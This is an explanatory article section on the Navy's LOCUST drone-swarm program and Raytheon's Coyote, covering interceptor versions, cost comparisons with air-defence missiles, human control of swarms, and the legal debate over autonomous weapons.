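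### The Coyote becomes an interceptor

The Coyote is better known for uses that have little to do with swarming. Raytheon has kept the name for several very different aircraft, so it is easy to credit LOCUST with things that came from elsewhere. The table separates the aircraft, using descriptions from TWZ, Military & Aerospace Electronics, Janes (2022) and Trevithick's *New Coyote Anti-Drone Interceptor Swaps Jet Engine For Rocket Power* (2026).

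| Version | Design | Main use | Connection with LOCUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | propeller, fold-out wings | surveillance, with an optional warhead | ONR flew it in the swarm demonstrations |
| Block 2 | small jet engine, fixed wings, shaped like a missile | shooting down drones | shared name and tube launch; no known link to the swarming work |
| Block 2C+RM | rocket motor in place of the jet | shooting down drones | as for Block 2 |
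| Block 3, strike version | electric motor and wings, larger than Block 1 | surveillance and attack | probable descendant of the swarming work |
| Block 3, as tested in 2021 | as above, with a non-kinetic warhead | disabling drones | shared Block 3 design; no known use of swarming |

According to TWZ, Raytheon announced the Block 2 in 2017, and the Army said in 2018 that it was buying it. ONR had promoted the Coyote as a cheap aircraft that would use up an enemy's expensive missiles. Within three years, the Army wanted it for defence against low-cost enemy aircraft.

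In one of the Army's systems, according to Janes, a radar and cameras detect and track a small drone, and the crew can then use electronic warfare against it or launch a Coyote. The Block 2 carries a radio-frequency seeker to home in on the target and a fragmentation warhead, according to Army Recognition's *Pentagon awards Raytheon $5.04B Army contract for Coyote counter-UAS and KuRFS radars*. Such an interceptor has to be fast and accurate, but it doesn't need to fly in formation with thirty others. LOCUST may have helped indirectly, by giving Raytheon practice in launching Coyotes soon after it bought the design. There is no public sign that the formation software went into the Block 2.

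In August 2021, Raytheon announced that a Block 3 Coyote had defeated a swarm of ten drones in a demonstration, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported. The Coyote carried a "non-kinetic" warhead, which disabled the drones without a collision or a blast. The swarm was the target, so the test, though easily mistaken for a LOCUST achievement, provides no evidence that Coyotes could attack as a swarm.

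The Army has since committed far more money to the Coyote than ONR publicly did. In September 2025 it gave Raytheon a contract worth $5.04 billion, with orders possible until September 2033. The contract also covers launchers and radars, so it can't be used to work out a price per interceptor. Specialist coverage can confuse the Coyote's versions. Army Recognition's article on the contract describes wings that unfold after launch, as the Block 1's do, but Janes lists the Block 2 as having fixed wings.

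In October 2026 Trevithick called the Block 2 interceptor "already combat proven" and reported that better attack drones had created a need for a Coyote that flies faster and farther. Raytheon responded with the Block 2C+RM, which Aviation Week's *Raytheon Reveals Rocket-Powered Coyote Interceptor* describes as fully rocket-powered. In a press release carried by Seapower Magazine as *RTX's Raytheon completes three successful tests of new Coyote upgrades* (2026), the company reported three successful tests 15 months after the project began as a concept. These were developmental tests that Raytheon paid for itself, so they don't show how the new version performs in service. Militarnyi's *Raytheon Equips Coyote with Rocket Motor, Giving It Surface-to-Air Missile Capabilities* (2026) classes the new version with surface-to-air missiles, the weapons that LOCUST's drones were supposed to exhaust.

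## What LOCUST contributed to the arguments over swarms and autonomous weapons

When ONR announced LOCUST in April 2015, military writers were already arguing that large numbers of cheap drones could overwhelm much more expensive defences, and diplomats were discussing weapons that choose their own targets. LOCUST became an example in both debates. It was more useful in the military debate, since the flights tested launching and formation flying, and no report of them mentions a target or a weapon.

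### The case for cheap numbers

ONR claimed that hundreds of drones would cost less than one tactical aircraft. At the 2016 price of $15,000 each, 300 Coyotes would cost $4.5 million, while a modern fighter costs tens of millions.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had made a fuller case six months before the announcement. In *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II*, Scharre (2014) argued that swarms of cooperating robots could bring greater mass, coordination, intelligence and speed to a battle. The report's recommendations, as summarized by CNAS (2014), included investigating low-cost swarming aircraft. LOCUST fits that description closely, though nothing public shows that ONR was acting on the report.

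*Robots at War and the Quality of Quantity* (Scharre, 2015) argued that American ships and aircraft had become so expensive that the military could buy fewer of them, so an enemy could concentrate its missiles on fewer targets. Cheap drones would instead force the enemy to use more ammunition, and the group could lose members and keep fighting. Most defences can also handle only so many threats at once. Even a laser, which costs little to fire, engages one target at a time and generally needs several seconds for each.

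A rough calculation shows how saturation works. Suppose a ship has one laser that reaches 3 km and needs five seconds per drone (both figures are only illustrative). If 31 Coyotes cross the 3 km line together at 60 knots, they reach the ship about 97 seconds later. In that time the laser can destroy

*97 ÷ 5 ≈ 19 drones*

and 12 get through. Now suppose they arrive in single file, spaced as they were when they left the tubes at Yuma. The last drone crosses the line 40 seconds after the first, so the laser has 137 seconds. It destroys 27 and only four get through.

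Arriving together triples the number of drones that get through, which is part of what Scharre meant by "a deluge is not a swarm" in *Unleash the Swarm* (2015). But drones can arrive together without communicating if they follow preset routes on a schedule, provided that the ship stays put and nothing goes wrong. Communication becomes valuable when the target moves, or when some drones are lost and the rest have to divide the remaining work. In this example, a second laser would stop all 31 drones, so the result depends heavily on how many weapons the defender has.

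### What the cost comparison leaves out

The 31 drones at Yuma cost about $465,000. Defense.info's *From Red Sea Defense to Epic Fury* (2026) puts the Navy's main air-defence missiles, the SM-2, SM-6 and ESSM, in the "low-to-mid millions per shot". At an assumed $2 million, the whole swarm costs less than a quarter of one missile. Firing one missile at each drone would cost $62 million, about 133 times the price of the swarm. (This sets a 2016 drone price against a 2026 missile price, but inflation explains very little of such a gap.)

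*Navy to Demo Swarming Drones at Sea in July* reported the $15,000 price "per unit" with no breakdown, so the figure may not include a jammer or warhead, and it probably excludes the launcher. Even if payloads and launchers tripled the cost per drone, the swarm would still cost less than one $2 million missile.

It matters a great deal against cheaper weapons. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Counter-UAS* puts the price of the APKWS, a guided rocket that fighters now fire at drones, at about $35,000. The Coyote itself, in its later role as an interceptor, falls between the two at an estimated $125,000, according to UNITED24 Media. The table assumes one shot per drone and no misses.

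| Defender's weapon | Price per shot | Cost against 31 drones | Multiple of the swarm's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval air-defence missile (assumed price) | $2 million | $62 million | 133 |
| Coyote interceptor | $125,000 | $3.9 million | 8.3 |
| APKWS guided rocket | $35,000 | $1.1 million | 2.3 |

The attacker still has the cost advantage in every row, but only narrowly in the last. Adding $20,000 per drone for a payload and launcher would raise the attacker's cost to that of the rocket, excluding the cost of flying the fighter. Guns cost even less per shot, but the radar must be able to track small, slow aircraft near the surface.

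Supporters of using cheap drones in large numbers can fairly reply that defenders may struggle to buy or build enough interceptors. Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense* notes that even supposedly affordable American interceptors often cost many times more than their typical target. In the article's production example, a defender builds 1,000 missiles a month that hit 95% of the time, while the attacker flies 5,000 drones. The missiles stop about 950 drones, leaving more than 4,000 for other weapons.

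The Coyote's limited performance is a more serious difficulty. At its cruising speed of about 100 km/h, according to StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2024), a swarm launched from 60 nautical miles away would need over an hour to arrive, and a warship steaming at 20 knots could move more than 20 nautical miles in that time. The drones would need updated target information on the way, or sensors good enough to find the ship themselves. A defender may also decline to fire a $2 million missile at a drone with a two-pound payload unless the drone is dangerous or resembles something that is.

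Scharre proposed solving the range problem by carrying the drones closer in submarines, robotic boats or pods left on the seabed. ONR's later contract for launching Coyotes from unmanned vessels follows the same logic. But the carrier adds to the cost of the system, and losing it before launch means losing the whole swarm.

Jamming affects swarms in particular. In *Counter-Swarm* (2015), Scharre described how a defender could "collapse" a swarm into uncoordinated individuals by cutting the links between them. Drones that coordinate by watching one another, as birds do, would be harder to jam by radio, though smoke or other interference could still blind them. The LOCUST drones shared information by radio, and ONR has published no test of them under jamming.

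Microwave weapons do more than any interceptor to offset a swarm's numbers, because one burst can disable electronics across a wide area. In 2015 Scharre considered their range too short for much beyond last-ditch defence. CNAS (2025) called them the technology most capable of defeating swarms, but said they were still emerging and urged wider use of guns and cheap rockets in the meantime. Bunching up helps drones against a laser, as the example showed, but it puts more of them inside a single microwave beam.

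The Locust laser, which is unrelated to the Navy's LOCUST program, is a defense against drones. Its manufacturer, AeroVironment, estimates that its systems have brought down over 1,000 small drones in four years of tests, demonstrations and exercises. That total is not a measure of how many drones the laser can handle at once, which is what matters when a swarm tries to saturate a defense.

### Have swarms been used in combat?

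War has severely tested the cost argument, but mostly without swarms. In the Red Sea, American warships shot down drones and missiles fired by the Houthi movement in Yemen. According to Defense.info, the defences worked, but the Navy was routinely using missiles on drones that cost orders of magnitude less. Each missile fired also left one fewer for a more dangerous attack. Axios' *Pentagon stares down "drone swarm" threat* (2024) described the drones used there and in Ukraine as largely "point-and-shoot weapons" controlled individually.

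ONR's argument about cost has held up well, even without the technology that set LOCUST apart. An attacker can impose these costs with drones that don't communicate with each other.

News reports often call any large drone attack a swarm. A 2021 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists limited the term to drones that communicate and coordinate with each other, and concluded that such swarms did not yet exist on the battlefield. It conceded that the distinction is blurry, since one application can now send commands to many drones at once.

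Bolen (2025), in *Achtung—Swarm!*, found that combat drones had so far operated individually or in small groups. Some of those groups may qualify as swarms, since Ukrainian units have reportedly used software from the company Swarmer that lets a handful of drones coordinate a strike. *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), an essay published in March, predicted that autonomous systems would "very soon" stop operating individually and would over time form groups the size of a platoon or battalion. None of these sources describes a coordinated attack by 30 or more drones, the scale of the Yuma flight.

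American swarm work also seems some way from routine use. In June 2025, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy Successfully Demonstrates Swarm Mission Planning Tech* described software that runs thousands of simulations to find the best mix of drones and sensors for a mission, a problem similar to the mixed-payload one that ONR took up after Yuma. The Navy was still looking for operational users for the software. Hoover Institution's *The Arsenal of Democracy* predicts that swarms will mature over the next five years but warns of "significant scaling problems".

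American planners now worry at least as much about being attacked by swarms as about using them. In *Countering the Swarm* (2025), Stacie Pettyjohn and Molly Campbell warn that massed Chinese drone attacks could overwhelm American forces and that the United States could lose a war over Taiwan. Scharre had suggested in 2015 that enemy swarms might be "the real game-changer", because much of the technology was commercial and easy to copy.

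LOCUST's contribution to this argument was mainly about launching drones. Future for Advanced Research and Studies' *Military Robots* cites it for its launchers, in a passage about hypothetical drones 3D-printed at 100,000 a day and used by the thousand. The citation is fair, because ONR showed that a small crew could get about 30 drones into the air in well under a minute. That removes one practical objection to using cheap drones in large numbers, though ONR did not test whether the drones could get past a defence.

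### Can one person control thirty drones?

ONR's promise that someone could always step in and take control is clear enough for a single remotely controlled aircraft, but much less clear for 31. In *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) concluded that directly controlling each member of a swarm is impossible and counterproductive. The operator has to direct the group and leave spacing, routes and the division of tasks to algorithms.

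If an operator needed two seconds to recall each drone individually, recalling all 31 would take 62 seconds. In that time, a Coyote at its 85-knot dash speed covers about 2.7 km. A useful stop command therefore has to reach the whole swarm at once. ONR has not said publicly whether LOCUST had such a command.

The operator also has to know when to use it. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, a paper for a European network of arms-control think tanks, reviewed the engineering research on this problem. Supervising is less tiring than steering but more boring, so attention drifts. When something goes wrong, the operator first has to work out what state the swarm is in, and people often misjudge this from its shape. The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of drones. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and 31 form

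*31 × 30 ÷ 2 = 465 pairs*

Commands meant to correct a swarm can make things worse, because drones take time to settle after an order. Verbruggen gives the example of a partly scattered swarm that breaks up further when the operator repeatedly tells it to regroup. Sometimes the best response is to wait, which researchers call "neglect benevolence", but an operator who thinks the swarm is about to hit the wrong target would probably find waiting hard.

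These findings apply most strongly to decentralised swarms, whose group behaviour emerges from many local decisions. LOCUST may have been easier to supervise, since FlightGlobal described its software as managing the drones centrally. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli rate central control as more predictable but more fragile. This links the military argument to the one about human control. Letting the drones decide more among themselves is the obvious remedy for jamming and losses, but it makes their behaviour harder to foresee and correct. Even if ONR's assurance was accurate at Yuma, it could be difficult to keep in a war.

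A commander can reduce the problem by limiting the area and duration of an attack before launch, when there is time to think. Verbruggen contrasts two existing air-defence systems, the Navy's Aegis and the Patriot. Aegis commanders write specific rules for each mission, and someone must insert a physical key before the system can fire. Patriot operators choose between pre-programmed modes, which leaves them less room to fit the system to the circumstances. Scharre adds that keeping people involved has a military benefit, because an enemy who hijacks a swarm would also have to fake the human authorisation.

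### Were the LOCUST drones autonomous weapons?

The drones, as reported in 2015 and 2016, were not autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definition. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. It excludes unarmed platforms. No public account of the flights mentions a live warhead, a weapon release or a drone selecting a target, and the village strike in ONR's video was an animation.

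Both versions of the directive expressly count a system that can select and engage targets itself as an autonomous weapon, even if a person supervises it and can override it. An armed LOCUST that picked its own targets would therefore qualify even with Mastroianni's operator watching throughout. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires that they allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and subjects many of them to a special senior review.

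The directive also defines a category of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. The table applies these categories to the flights and to later plans.

| Case | Who selects the target | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| Flights of 2015 and 2016, as reported | no target reported | not a weapon system |
| ONR's 2018 outline for striking a fixed target | found by satellites, aircraft or troops before launch | semi-autonomous, if an operator chooses the target and the drones attack only that |
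| Mastroianni's imagined order to "go kill something" | not stated | depends on whether the operator or the drones choose |
| Coyote Block 3 | not stated publicly | unknown |

ONR had weapons in mind. Mastroianni told Vice in 2015 that the drones "could be weaponized", and Fighter Sweep quoted a speaker who imagined robots "sensing, locating and maybe killing" ahead of the Marines. But Popular Science's *The Coyote swarming drone can deploy for aerial warfare—or hurricanes* described the 2021 Navy contract as one to turn some Coyotes into an autonomous swarming weapon, which suggests that this had not yet been done.

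### Does flying together lead to choosing targets?

Drones can keep formation without being able to recognise a target, and solving the first problem helps very little with the second. Critics have a better argument when they say that using swarms creates pressure to remove human approval. Once one person supervises 30 drones, asking that person to approve every attack recreates the bottleneck that the swarm was built to remove. Jamming adds to this pressure, since a drone that must wait for permission cannot attack if it loses its link. *The Autonomous Battlefield* predicts that the side that waits for human approval will lose. Verbruggen also points out that research on unarmed swarms can help the development of armed ones.

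ONR's work offers some support for this concern. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe CARACaS, the robotic-boat software which LOCUST was to borrow from, as aiming to let boats identify and classify unknown vessels and decide which boat should approach. This is well short of attacking a vessel, but it is closer to target selection than anything reported from the LOCUST flights. The same researchers were working on both coordination and recognition, though the drones demonstrated only coordination.

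A person could still decide whether a swarm attacks. Scharre, an enthusiast for swarms, wanted people to stay "in the loop" for high-consequence actions such as the use of force. A designer could let the drones find and rank targets but require a person to approve the attack as a whole. That person might not, however, have enough time and information to make the approval more than a formality.

### The argument over new law

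LOCUST became public at an awkward time for the Navy. Vice noted that a UN meeting in Geneva on "killer robots" had taken place the week before its interview. Governments had begun those talks in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, swarms have been a side issue in the talks. Critics have also mentioned LOCUST in passing. *The Importance Of Not Having Autonomous Killer Robots* (Current Affairs, 2018) mentioned it in parentheses, mostly because of its name.

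Campaigners want a treaty that keeps people in control of force. Human Rights Watch co-founded Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 270 organisations, and argues that autonomous weapons violate human rights obligations in both policing and war. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch told The Cipher Brief that human control is "a moral imperative" and necessary for accountability. Swarms add a concern about scale, and Article 36's *Swarms* (2019) reports fears that unlimited numbers of armed mini-drones could become "scalable weapons of mass destruction".

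Supporters of a ban and supporters of regulation disagree largely about which weapons to prohibit. Even Human Rights Watch wants governments to prohibit some systems and regulate others, Common Dreams reported. Many supporters of regulation likewise want to ban weapons that nobody can adequately control and to limit the targets, area and duration of the rest. Such a treaty might allow a LOCUST-type swarm to attack one pre-selected radar but not to search a city for fighters.

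Opponents of new law argue that the laws of war already require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants with any weapon, and that states must already review new weapons for legality. They also doubt that a treaty could define the weapons it covers. Verbruggen, who takes the control problem seriously, concedes that supporters of "meaningful human control" disagree about what it means. In 2018 the United States called the concept divisive and Russia called it politicising. A state can still set its own rules without a treaty, and in January 2026 a publication of the U.S. Army War College called for unambiguous criteria for employing lethal autonomous weapons.

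Diplomacy has moved slowly, and there still appears to be no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 144 states at a conference in Vienna in April 2024, where the chair's summary affirmed a commitment to new international law. The UN General Assembly held its first meeting on the subject in May 2025. In Geneva, the expert group had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement for the convention's review conference, scheduled for November 2026. Decisions there require consensus, so any one state can block them.
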